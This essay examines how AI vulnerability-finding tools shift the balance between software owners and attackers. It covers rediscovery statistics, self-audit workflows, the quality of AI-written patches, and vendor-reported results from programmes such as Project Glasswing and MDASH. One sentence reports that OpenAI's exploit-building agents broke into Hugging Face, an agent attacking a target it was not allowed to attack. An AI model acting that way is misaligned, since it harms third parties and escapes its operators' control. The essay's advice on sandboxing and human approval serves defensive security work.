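Sometimes the owner doesn't have to find every flaw. Louis Nyffenegger (2026), founder of the security training company PentesterLab, argued in March that this helps give defenders the edge. An attack on a well-protected system usually chains several flaws: one lets the attacker corrupt memory, another opens a way out of the sandbox, and a third gives control of the operating system. The attack fails if any of these steps fails. An owner can audit one layer each week, and can rewrite code that looks fragile without first proving that anyone could exploit it. That saves some triage, the work of checking whether a reported flaw is real and serious, but as Murphy and Stone point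 out, security fixes can introduce new flaws.

Nyffenegger also argues that owners have better tools. Teams that develop exploits for sale work in secrecy, often without an internet connection, so they can't send their material to a commercial model. They rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, but these are months behind the best models. Owners can send their own code to any model. This argument is weaker for ordinary criminals. They reveal little by asking a commercial model about a popular open-source program, and their main obstacle is the model's safety filter.

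### The attacker's advantages

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists advantages for each side, including two that seem to conflict. Attackers need only one success, but they must get through all the defences. Which matters more depends on the target. A single flaw is often enough to rob a smart contract, while taking over a computer through its browser usually requires a chain of flaws. Nyffenegger's argument about breaking one link therefore applies much more to browser makers than to smart contract owners.

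Attackers also choose whom to attack, when, and for what purpose.

False alarms take up much of an owner's time, but an attacker loses little more than computing time to them. The attacker also has no repairs to make. Lohn lists the need for reliability as a burden on defenders, and repairs are a good example, because a patch that breaks the product for one customer in ten is not useful. An exploit can be useful even if it works only one time in ten.

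Finally, a fix protects only the users who install it. Attackers can go on using the flaw against everyone else, sometimes for years.

### How many flaws survive a thorough search?

Finding every flaw is hard, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a program contains 20 exploitable flaws and the owner's tool has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. On average, it misses two. The chance that it finds all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so about 88% of the time at least one flaw remains for an attacker to exploit.

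Repeating the search helps most if the passes are independent. The probability that three passes all miss a given flaw is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and the chance of finding all 20 flaws rises from 12% to 98%. But if every pass misses the same flaws, the second and third find nothing new, and the chance stays at 12%.

Real tools fall somewhere between these extremes. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, every model missed the same four of 22 flaws in smart contracts. If each of these 20 flaws had the same chance of being missed by every model, repeated passes could not raise the chance of a clean program above about 2%. That is probably too pessimistic, because attackers had exploited the flaws in that test, so any checks the contracts' owners made had already missed them. Still, an owner would probably gain more from adding a different model, a fuzzer or a human reviewer than from running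 the same tool again.

The owner's chances improve when an attack must pass through several layers of software, because removing every flaw from one layer stops it. Suppose there are three layers, each with 20 flaws, and the owner has time for three independent passes. Spending all three on one layer gives a 98% chance of clearing it, while one pass over each layer gives only a 32% chance of clearing at least one. An owner with limited time therefore does better to concentrate on one layer, provided attackers cannot bypass it.

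### What if the attacker's tool has the same blind spots?

A surviving flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it. The table continues the example of 20 flaws, starting after the owner has made one pass and fixed every flaw found.

| Attacker's tool | Surviving flaws found, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Misses everything the owner's tool misses | 0 | 0% |
| Finds 50% of flaws, with unrelated blind spots | 1.0 | 64% |
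| Finds 90% of flaws, with unrelated blind spots | 1.8 | 85% |
| Finds every flaw | 2.0 | 88% |

An attacker who runs the same tool as the owner, with the same blind spots, finds nothing the owner missed. An attacker with a much weaker tool succeeds 64% of the time if its blind spots are unrelated to those of the owner's tool. In this example, whether the two tools differ matters more than which is stronger.

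A stronger tool is dangerous mainly because it can find flaws that the owner's tool cannot. If a new model found everything the owner's tool finds and half of the flaws that tool misses, its user would have a 64% chance of finding a flaw that remained after the owner's audit. An audit can therefore go out of date when a better model appears, even if the code hasn't changed.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

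An owner who keeps finding and fixing flaws may still not run short of them, as researchers argued long before AI tools existed. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), analysed 1,391 flaws in widely used software, most of them made public between 1997 and 2002. If repairs were noticeably reducing the number of remaining flaws, discoveries should have slowed as each program aged, but Rescorla found no clear slowdown in any of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. Even on assumptions that favoured searching, the number of remaining flaws took about 2.5 years to fall by half.

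Rescorla concluded that finding and disclosing flaws might do more harm than good. If the supply is so large, an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw as a well-meaning researcher, but announcing the flaw tells every attacker about it. Let p be the probability that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw. Let C(public) be the cost of attacks after an announcement, and C(private) the extra cost of attacks while only a few attackers know. Disclosure lowers the expected cost only if:

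p × (C(private) + C(public)) > C(public)

If secret attacks would cost a quarter as much as public ones, for example, p would have to exceed 80%.

This argument is weak against a search before release. Nobody is running the program yet, so fixing the flaw exposes no one, and C(public) on the right-hand side falls to zero. Preventing even an unlikely attack is then a gain, apart from the cost of the search and repair. Rescorla made a similar point in a footnote, where he wrote that the calculation changes if developers can fix flaws without disclosing them.

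Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), answered Rescorla with more carefully collected data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritised security. They counted 140 flaws over 7.5 years, of which 87 (62%) were already in the code when the study began. Developers fixed 51 of those 87 in roughly the first three years and 21 in the last three. The statistical evidence of a decline was strong, but the decline was slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for the original flaws. This is close to Rescorla's most favourable estimate, so the two sides disagreed more about whether the data showed a decline than about its speed.

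Later work supports Ozment and Schechter. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure with age, although today's developers do not necessarily write safer code.

The early studies were weak because nobody knew how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports can fall because flaws have become scarce or because researchers have lost interest. AI tools make it easier to tell which is happening, since an owner can run the same search at the same cost every few months and compare the results. AI tools also help developers write code faster, which adds new flaws. Murphy and Stone expect AI review to reduce flaws per line of code but take no position on whether the total will fall.

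### How often do two people find the same flaw?

An owner's fix hurts an attacker only if the attacker had found the same flaw or would have found it. When humans did the searching, it was fairly uncommon for both to find the same flaw.

Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), examined 182 flaws that Microsoft credited to outside finders between 2002 and 2004. At least 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders while Microsoft was preparing the fix. The true number is probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone.

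*Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes a study by the research organisation RAND of about 200 zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developer. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND found an average of 6.9 years between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure, according to the security firm Flashpoint. A quarter of the flaws lasted no more than about 18 months and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years, according to another security firm, Sophos. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* gives RAND's estimate that someone else would find about 6% of such flaws within a year.

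Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate among more than 2,600 flaws. Different people had independently found 12.7% of the flaws overall, 10.8% of those in Chrome, 14% in Firefox and 21.9% in Android. The first version of the paper gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, which Herr and colleagues lowered after discovering that some duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

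Of the two 2017 studies, RAND's examined flaws that their finders had kept secret, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had reported. The secret ones may well have been harder to find. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint presentation by Ablon, Herr and colleagues, gives two possible explanations for a low rate of overlap. Flaws may be so common that fixing one gives little protection, or so hard to find that few other people will find the same one.

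AI search should increase the overlap between the flaws an owner finds and those an attacker holds, partly because it finds a larger share of all flaws. In Rescorla's model, the chance of rediscovering a flaw is at most the share of all flaws that people ever find. If an owner's search finds 90% of the flaws, it will also find about 90% of those that an independent attacker holds.

The other reason is that both sides may use similar models. In 2005, Ozment had already named similar tools as an obvious cause of rediscovery. There is a little evidence of this from AI tools. A Hacker News discussion quotes a statement, apparently from OpenAI, about dnsmasq, a small open-source networking program. It says that OpenAI's Codex Security tool had independently identified code patterns corresponding to four of six flaws that dnsmasq's developers later fixed. That would be far above the human rediscovery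 rates, but six flaws in one program are too few to establish a rate for AI tools.

A large overlap between the flaws that owners and attackers find helps the owner only if the owner fixes them quickly. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report. If the same model is available to everyone, an owner who finds a flaw in released software should assume that someone else may find it soon.

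### Could more searching help attackers first?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides search harder for vulnerabilities, attackers benefit at first and defenders later.

Their model has N flaws in total. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and fixes D, with no connection between the two searches. Until one side has found everything, the average number of flaws that the attacker can use is:

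A × (N − D) / N

With 20 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives the averages below. The last column also assumes that each side has an independent chance of finding each flaw.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 62% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

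When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, further searching lets the defender remove more of the flaws the attacker knows about than the attacker gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because attackers go through the gap.

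When a single flaw is enough to compromise a piece of software, its owner needs almost complete coverage or a second layer of defence. Raising coverage from 50% to 90% cuts the attacker's usable flaws by nearly two-thirds, but there is still an 85% chance that the attacker has at least one.

The model also assumes that no new flaws appear and that the last flaw is as easy to find as the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds if flaws become harder to find or if attackers and defenders tend to find the same ones. More overlap between the flaws each side finds favours the defender, so Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automated tools ambiguous.

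Nobody has measured where real software falls on this curve. The best detection scores in the smart-contract tests ranged from 37.5% to 65%. If attackers and owners found similar shares of the flaws in practice, and their finds were independent, both would be near the middle of the table, where owners fare worst.

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, also expect AI to benefit attackers more in the short term, though defenders may benefit more later if they coordinate. They found that most AI attacks on software had occurred only in research settings, while AI-assisted fraud against people was already common. Defenders were using AI to detect intrusions but not yet widely to triage and repair flaws. The forecast fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern but does little to confirm it, because part of the attackers' lead came from defenders' slow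 adoption of the tools.

### Organisations that update slowly

A more serious limitation of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is that it treats a flaw as useless to attackers once a defender has found it. Attackers can still use the flaw against any copy of the software until someone writes a fix and the user installs it. In the example with 90% coverage on each side, the attacker has an average of 1.8 usable flaws against an up-to-date copy, but all 18 against a copy with none of the fixes.

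Murphy and Stone argue that much of the economy is in this position. They call companies that rely on old software, have few security staff and install fixes late "trailing-edge organizations". In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The scaling argument requires companies to invest more in defence as attacks improve, and these companies don't. If the share of the 20 flaws that the attacker finds rises from 10% to 90% while the defender still finds 10%, the number the attacker can use rises from 1.8 to 16.2.

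In 2017, the WannaCry attack locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused over $4 billion in losses. It used a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The same year, staff at Equifax, a US credit agency, responded within days to a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source toolkit for building websites, but they missed one old application. Attackers used that application to take records on about 148 million Americans. An internal audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems.

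In both cases, the software's owner had already fixed the flaw. A search before the original release could have prevented the attacks, but a later one could protect only the users who installed the resulting fix.

Many slow organisations have escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to change this by making each attack cheaper, helping less skilled attackers and making attacks harder to trace. Cases from 2017 can't show how many more attacks AI will cause, but the mechanism is plausible because it also makes small smart contracts worth scanning.

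Murphy and Stone argue that these companies shouldn't wait until attacks increase to spend more on security, because many would then be competing for the same few specialists, and replacing old systems can take years. As with smart contracts, owners also have less reason to prevent damage that falls on their customers. AI can help these companies, for example by keeping a list of every machine and program, which might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. But every company's network is different, so such a tool takes more work to install than one that reviews code.

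In July 2026, Nyffenegger qualified this argument in a piece published by PentesterLab. Nyffenegger still believed that defenders had the edge, but wrote that attackers had become much faster at reconstructing a flaw from its published fix. When an owner fixes one flaw in an exploit chain, the fix protects only the users who install it, and they now have less time to do so.

Automatic updates give owners some control over copies already in use, and Rescorla recommended them for this reason. They work less well when the code is built into someone else's product. After the 2014 discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, users of web servers and browsers could update quickly, but users of products such as industrial control systems had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its own software. This took weeks, and products whose manufacturers had gone out of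 business never received the fix.

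## How do owners use these tools on their own code, and what have they found?

Owners use exploit generators as part of a repeated process. They decide what the software must protect, let an AI agent search an isolated copy for flaws, confirm each finding, fix the real flaws and add tests that catch the same mistakes if they return. In 2026 large owners found hundreds or thousands of flaws this way, including 271 in a single version of the Firefox browser. Much of the effort goes into checking. A Microsoft and GitHub pilot on six open-source projects cut thousands of raw findings to 99 reports, and the projects had fixed 55 of those flaws by mid-November. The number of attacks such repairs prevent is much harder to determine, and most of the published flaw counts come from companies that make the tools.

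### The steps of a self-audit

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) looks after open-source software for running online services. In *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (April 2026), it called on developers to find and fix flaws before attackers used them. It expected so many patches that the systems for releasing and installing them would come under strain.

In May, *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) offered a practical guide, mainly for maintainers who receive AI-generated reports and the researchers who send them. In October, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) released a practical guide for developers who want to search their own code. It keeps to general principles because particular products change too quickly.

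Before scanning, owners write a threat model, a short account of what the software does, how someone could attack it and what they do about that. It can also list unsupported uses. Aniszczyk and colleagues note that scanners often report an impressive attack that works only if the attacker already controls the machine, or if the user has chosen a strange setting that the documentation forbids. The maintainers of an image library, for example, might treat a crash caused by a stranger's picture as serious, but ignore one that requires a change to the server's own settings. With this in writing, they can dismiss the second kind of report in a minute.

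Next, the owner prepares a copy of the program for the agent to attack. OpenSSF advises developers to run the agent in a sandbox, keep logs, require human approval for risky actions and have a way to stop everything at once. An agent that can build exploits can also use them on the wrong target, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

The owner also has to choose a model. Aniszczyk and colleagues point out that a company can keep its source code private by running an open model on its own computers, though it may give up some advanced features. They also warn that even experienced users can spend a whole budget on a single task. Owners can build on the systems teams made for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which the OSS-CRS project now maintains as open-source software. OpenSSF advises beginners to start with a simple request to a reasonably good model rather than wait for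 access to the best one.

Agents can run code as well as read it when they search for vulnerabilities. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how they can run a fuzzer on a software library. The agent writes the small programs that the fuzzer needs to reach the library's functions, creates starting inputs, runs the fuzzer and uses the results to plan the next attempt. This automates tedious work that experts used to do.

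A model's output varies from run to run, so one search will probably miss flaws that another would find. OpenSSF recommends repeating the search with several approaches until further runs find nothing useful. This is a sensible rule for when to stop searching, but finding nothing more is weak evidence that the code has no flaws left, because every run may miss the same ones.

A separate step should then confirm or reject each finding. OpenSSF warns that an agent asked to find and confirm vulnerabilities at the same time often dismisses real ones. This fits the results of ExploitGym, where some models gave up early after wrongly classifying a flaw as unexploitable. The owner also merges duplicates, since several runs may describe the same flaw in different words.

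Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that a developer needs one to eight hours to review a vulnerability report, which would cost $100 to $800 at an illustrative wage of $100 an hour. The earlier calculation for smart contracts used a cost of $200 per false alarm, which gave the owner a break-even value of $50,000. A cost of $100 would lower that value to $30,000, and a cost of $800 would raise it to $170,000. Engineers can probably check a finding in their own code faster than a stranger's report, so the cost per finding in a self-audit should usually fall towards the lower end of the $100 to $800 range.

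The owner then judges how serious each confirmed flaw is. Aniszczyk and colleagues warn that AI models exaggerate severity, partly because they lack information about how people use the software and what other protections are in place. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on a programme that gives owners of important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, supports the warning. Reviewers checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved the rating. An owner who followed the model's ratings would have treated hundreds of lesser problems as urgent.

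After repairing a flaw, the owner adds a regression test, which runs automatically whenever someone changes the code and fails if the flaw returns. OpenSSF suggests that owners also turn fixed flaws into rules for a static scanner or new targets for a fuzzer. These checks keep working even if the owner stops paying for an AI model.

The owner then releases the fix and repeats the process for the next version or when a better model appears. OpenSSF also recommends checking every change before it becomes part of the program, which takes less effort than looking for a mistake later.

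### What does a working proof add?

A proof of concept lets an engineer see a flaw occur instead of reasoning about whether it could. Some flaws appear only in unusual circumstances, and maintainers can spend a long time trying to reproduce them from a written description. Aniszczyk and colleagues say a proof of concept saves much of that time and shows the maintainer exactly which behaviour to correct.

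Requiring a way to reproduce each reported flaw also filters out bad reports. *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, a blog post, recommends that projects adopt this rule because a report without a reproduction takes almost no effort to generate. The post informally estimates that the rule would cut the proportion of worthless reports tenfold. Owners can apply it to their own scanners, with an exception for flaws that are hard to demonstrate automatically, such as a mistake in who may read a customer's file, which may not cause a crash.

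Owners seldom need a full exploit, because a crash is usually reason enough to repair the code. Building an exploit is worthwhile mainly when the owner has more flaws than engineers can fix or wants to test a defence.

An attacker could also use any of these proofs, so Aniszczyk and colleagues advise people to share them through a private channel and keep them secret until a fix is public. A company with proofs of 400 serious flaws in its code has done much of an attacker's research. It should control access to that collection at least as carefully as to its source code, because a thief who copied it would not need to search the code for flaws.

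Regression tests create a related problem for open-source projects, whose tests are usually public. A test that triggers the old flaw also shows attackers how to trigger it in copies that users have not updated. Maintainers can release the fix first and publish the test later, but in the meantime outside contributors could reintroduce the flaw without noticing.

### Why people still review the fixes

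The owner can rerun the proof of concept on the repaired program. If it still works, the repair has failed. The repair may be incomplete even if the proof of concept stops working, because a patch can block one input and leave other routes to the same flaw open. This matters more when an AI model writes the patch, since the model may produce one that only passes the test it was given.

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet describe a test at the password-manager company 1Password. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six recent, complex flaws, varying the instructions and the amount of help. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route to exploitation without wrongly changing what the program did. Some patches covered only part of the vulnerable code, and others passed the tests but left the underlying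 mistake in place.

Wheeler's October guide, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (2026), reports a 26.0% success rate for repairs that needed substantial changes in several places. On average, 53.9% of patches left the flaw unresolved, added a new one or did both. The remaining fifth apparently repaired the flaw but changed the program's behaviour.

The security firm Trail of Bits disputed the experiment. Its review found that some instructions specified the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and that the models ran at their default reasoning setting instead of the highest. Excluding cases where the model appeared to have used the official fix, the review found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. But Trail of Bits considers 86% a large overestimate of the share of complete repairs.

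Even if the 26% is too low, the gap between the two figures is a good reason not to rely only on the original exploit as a test. PatchBench, a benchmark of flaws in C and C++ programs, gives a less disputed estimate. It includes steps against memorized fixes and checks that each patch removes the flaw itself and leaves the program working. Wheeler reports that AI systems succeeded about half the time. The best system solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 of the 213 tasks went unsolved by every system.

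Mierczuk and colleagues argue that using AI to repair complex flaws may waste effort, because a reviewer who understands the code well enough to judge the patch could often have written it. The argument is weaker for simple flaws. Wheeler considers AI especially good at repairs confined to a few neighbouring lines, and a reviewer can check those quickly. Owners can reasonably let a model draft simple repairs and give complicated ones to an engineer who knows the program.

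### What have owners found?

The table lists the main published results. Claude Security is Anthropic's scanning tool for companies, and MDASH is the code name of a Microsoft scanning system.

| Code searched | Who searched it | Result | Who published the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | Mozilla, with Mythos Preview | 271 flaws found and fixed | Anthropic |
| Cloudflare's most important systems | Cloudflare, with Mythos Preview | 2,000 bugs found, 400 of them serious | Anthropic |
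| Companies' own code, over three weeks | Claude Security customers | More than 2,100 flaws patched | Anthropic |
| Linux kernel | Microsoft, with MDASH | 59 reports, 38 fixes accepted | Microsoft |
| Six open-source projects | Microsoft and GitHub, with MDASH | 99 reports, 55 flaws fixed | Microsoft and GitHub |

In every row of the table, the company that published the count either makes the tool or is owned by the company that does. No row describes an owner who searched carefully and found little. Such owners probably exist, but neither they nor the tool makers have much reason to publish that result, so the table is a poor guide to what a typical owner would find.

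According to Anthropic, the 271 flaws in Firefox 150 were over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla had presumably fixed those earlier flaws before the second search, which makes the larger number more impressive.

The comparison has no control group, though. Between the two searches, Mozilla's engineers gained experience with AI tools, and they may have spent more money or covered more of the code. To measure the model's contribution, Mozilla would have to run both models on the same version of the code with the same budget, and compare the results with what fuzzers and human reviewers found in the same period. Mythos Preview far outscored older models in tests, so the stronger model probably accounts for much of the increase, but nobody can calculate its share from these two numbers.

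Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, according to OpenSSF. If that total includes all 271 flaws, Mythos Preview accounts for 64% of it. Google's Chrome team also reported a huge rise in fixes during 2026 because of flaws that AI had found. OpenSSF calls a web browser something of a worst case. Browsers are very large programs that open files from any website a user visits, so owners of small programs can expect far fewer flaws.

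Many of these repairs probably did not prevent an attack. At the rediscovery rates that RAND (6%) and Herr and colleagues (12.7%) reported in 2017, other people would have found about 16 to 34 of the 271 flaws. AI tools have probably raised those rates, but some finders would have reported the flaws instead of exploiting them, and Firefox's other defences would have stopped some attacks.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in the systems its service depends on most, and rated 400 of them as high or critical. Anthropic adds that Cloudflare's team considers the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. That would help owners, since false alarms can be their largest burden, but Anthropic gives no figure for either rate. Cloudflare's engineers would have had to dismiss 200 false alarms if the tool had raised one for every ten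 real bugs, or 2,000 if it had raised one for every real bug.

Cloudflare is one of roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic says that most partners found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month, and that several reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also gives a total of more than 10,000 serious flaws, but it credits them to the partners alone in one passage and to the partners and itself together in another. If the total includes Anthropic's own findings, it may count some of the thousands of suspected serious flaws from its scans of open-source projects that nobody had yet checked.

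Outsiders cannot yet verify most of these results because Anthropic is withholding details until users have installed the fixes. This is responsible, but it means readers must rely on the company's summary. The partners' software releases offer some independent support. A recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing.

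Companies used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic attributes this speed partly to companies being able to change their own code immediately, while a flaw in open-source software usually has to be disclosed privately to a volunteer. The count doesn't show how serious the flaws were, how many companies took part or how many of the patches were complete repairs.

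The customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. It had exploited very few of the flaws in ExploitGym, yet it helped companies patch more than 2,000 flaws in their own code. Owners evidently don't need a model that is good at building exploits to find and patch flaws, at least in code that nobody has searched this way before. Opus 4.7 is much less useful to an attacker who wants to take over a hardened system.

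### MDASH on Windows, Linux and six smaller projects

Microsoft has used MDASH as an owner, as an outsider and as an invited helper. By July 2026 it was running the system on Windows code, according to *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do* (Endicott, 2026). It aimed to find problems earlier, draft repairs and check the changes, with people still involved at each stage. Microsoft expected each security update to contain more fixes as a result. A larger update can mean that the owner is catching up with old flaws or that the code contains more of them, so customers cannot judge from the size alone whether Windows has become safer.

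*Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes 59 reports that Microsoft researchers sent to the kernel's developers. When Microsoft published the results, the developers had merged fixes for 38 (64%), and 33 had received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. These figures are more convincing than a tool maker's own count of findings, because a merged fix means that someone outside Microsoft agreed the code needed changing.

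The researchers also built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Unless some of those exploits combined several flaws, at least 30 of the 38 merged fixes were for flaws that the researchers had not used to demonstrate a takeover. The kernel's developers evidently accepted fixes without requiring such a demonstration.

Kernel developers use AI on their own code too. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, uses it to prepare fixes and submits those instead of bug reports, according to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*. This removes most of the triage, since the person who finds the flaw also knows what a good repair looks like and which changes the other developers will accept. The post also describes how two projects changed their rules to cope with outside reports. The kernel's developers made their reporting channel public so that people could see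 what others had already sent. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for minor findings because the payments encouraged people to submit AI output in bulk.

Microsoft designed its third use of MDASH around the maintainers' shortage of time. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, describes a pilot that turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. Software related to these projects has more than 20 billion downloads a month, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

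A Microsoft model called MAI Cyber scanned the code first. GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out how to repair it. The maintainers received a report only after these steps. An outside team did most of the work, so the pilot was not quite a self-audit, but the same filtering would suit an owner with separate security and development teams.

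If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one raw finding in 20 became a report. Many of the rest were duplicates, so they were not necessarily false alarms, but the maintainers would have had to read them to find out. An ImageMagick maintainer told the organisers that understanding a security report usually takes 30 minutes to an hour before any repair can begin. At that rate, 2,000 raw findings would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or six months to a year of full-time work for one person. The 99 reports would take 50 to 99 hours, and less if the suggested repairs helped.

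Paid specialists did the filtering in the pilot. 商傳媒 puts their manual checking at about two days per project, or 12 days in all. That comes to about an hour for each finished report if one researcher worked on each project, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked together. Both figures are within the one to eight hours that Aniszczyk and colleagues give for reviewing a report, so the pilot may have moved the work from volunteers to paid specialists more than it reduced it, though that still helps the volunteers.

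By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws (56%), and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release. 商傳媒 does not report how many of the 99 reports maintainers accepted. If they fixed only flaws they considered real, they accepted at least 56%, since the other 44 may include some reports that were still waiting for attention and others that maintainers had rejected.

The pilot also had no comparison group of similar projects that received raw findings, or reports without suggested repairs. The six projects came from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which already supports maintainers in other ways. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes a round of the fund that gave projects money, expert guidance and security tools, along with help in using AI. Any improvement in such projects could be due to the money or advice as much as the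 AI.

Other companies offer open-source maintainers similar help. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes Anthropic's free OSS Scanner, which sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes. OpenAI has a programme called Patch the Planet. Someone still has to review, test and release each fix. After the MDASH pilot, one of Netty's maintainers said the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to repairing them, which depended entirely on how much time the maintainers had.

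## Can owners fix flaws as fast as the tools find them?

Open-source projects have so far been unable to fix flaws as fast as the tools find them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to their maintainers and knew of patches for 629 (12%). That share had doubled since May, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled. Companies with paid engineers seem to repair their own code much faster. Open-source projects lack people with time to check a report, write a repair that removes the flaw, and release it, and AI models can do only part of that work reliably.

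### From candidate to patch

Anthropic uses Claude Mythos Preview and other models to search widely used open-source software for flaws, and publishes running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The table gives the totals for 2 November, with definitions based on Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Stage | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Every separate crash or suspected flaw that a model produced | 37,966 |
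| Reviewed | Candidates that one of six outside security firms examined | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | Reviewed candidates that the firm judged to be real | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | Confirmed flaws that a maintainer has heard about privately | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | Findings that went to a maintainer without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged | Reports that a maintainer answered | 3,635 |
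| Patched | Reported flaws that the project has since fixed | 629 |

The two kinds of report total 5,087, across 680 projects. Anthropic calls these flaws "disclosed". Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that the word here means Anthropic has told the maintainers, not the public.

Outside review is slow because a firm has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. The firms had examined only 17% of the candidates. Up to 4,147 confirmed flaws had not yet gone to a maintainer. Some of these duplicate known problems, but Anthropic says many real ones are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Most reports (63%) went out without this review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Maintainers get these findings sooner but have to check them themselves.

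### What does the 94.2% measure?

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but no firm had examined 31,590 of the 37,966 candidates. The overall accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if all the unexamined candidates are false, to 99%, if they are all real. The reviewed candidates are also a poor sample of the rest, because Anthropic gives priority to the ones that look most serious.

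"Confirmed" is also a lenient standard. It includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code rarely runs.

The data-transfer program curl offers a small test of unreviewed findings. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent the curl project 45 suspected vulnerabilities, 44 of which it had rated as low severity. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it was meant to fix.

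41 of the 45 findings (91%) described a real defect, which is close to the firms' rate, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability, so another project might have accepted more of the findings as vulnerabilities. Even so, a tool that reliably finds defects can mislabel most of them as vulnerabilities.

### Why have projects patched so few?

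By 22 May, according to the figures Coopersmith recorded, projects had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%). Over the next 23 weeks, the totals grew by about 150 reports and 23 patches a week, and the number of unpatched flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. The share of flaws patched rose to 12%, but part of that increase may be due to Anthropic removing many duplicate reports from its count in November.

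Many of the reports are recent, and Anthropic has normally given maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted about 2,300 reported flaws on Anthropic's public list in late August. If that list was nearly complete, more than half of the 5,087 reports were under ten weeks old on 2 November. But even if all 629 patches were for the older reports, projects would have patched only about 27% of those.

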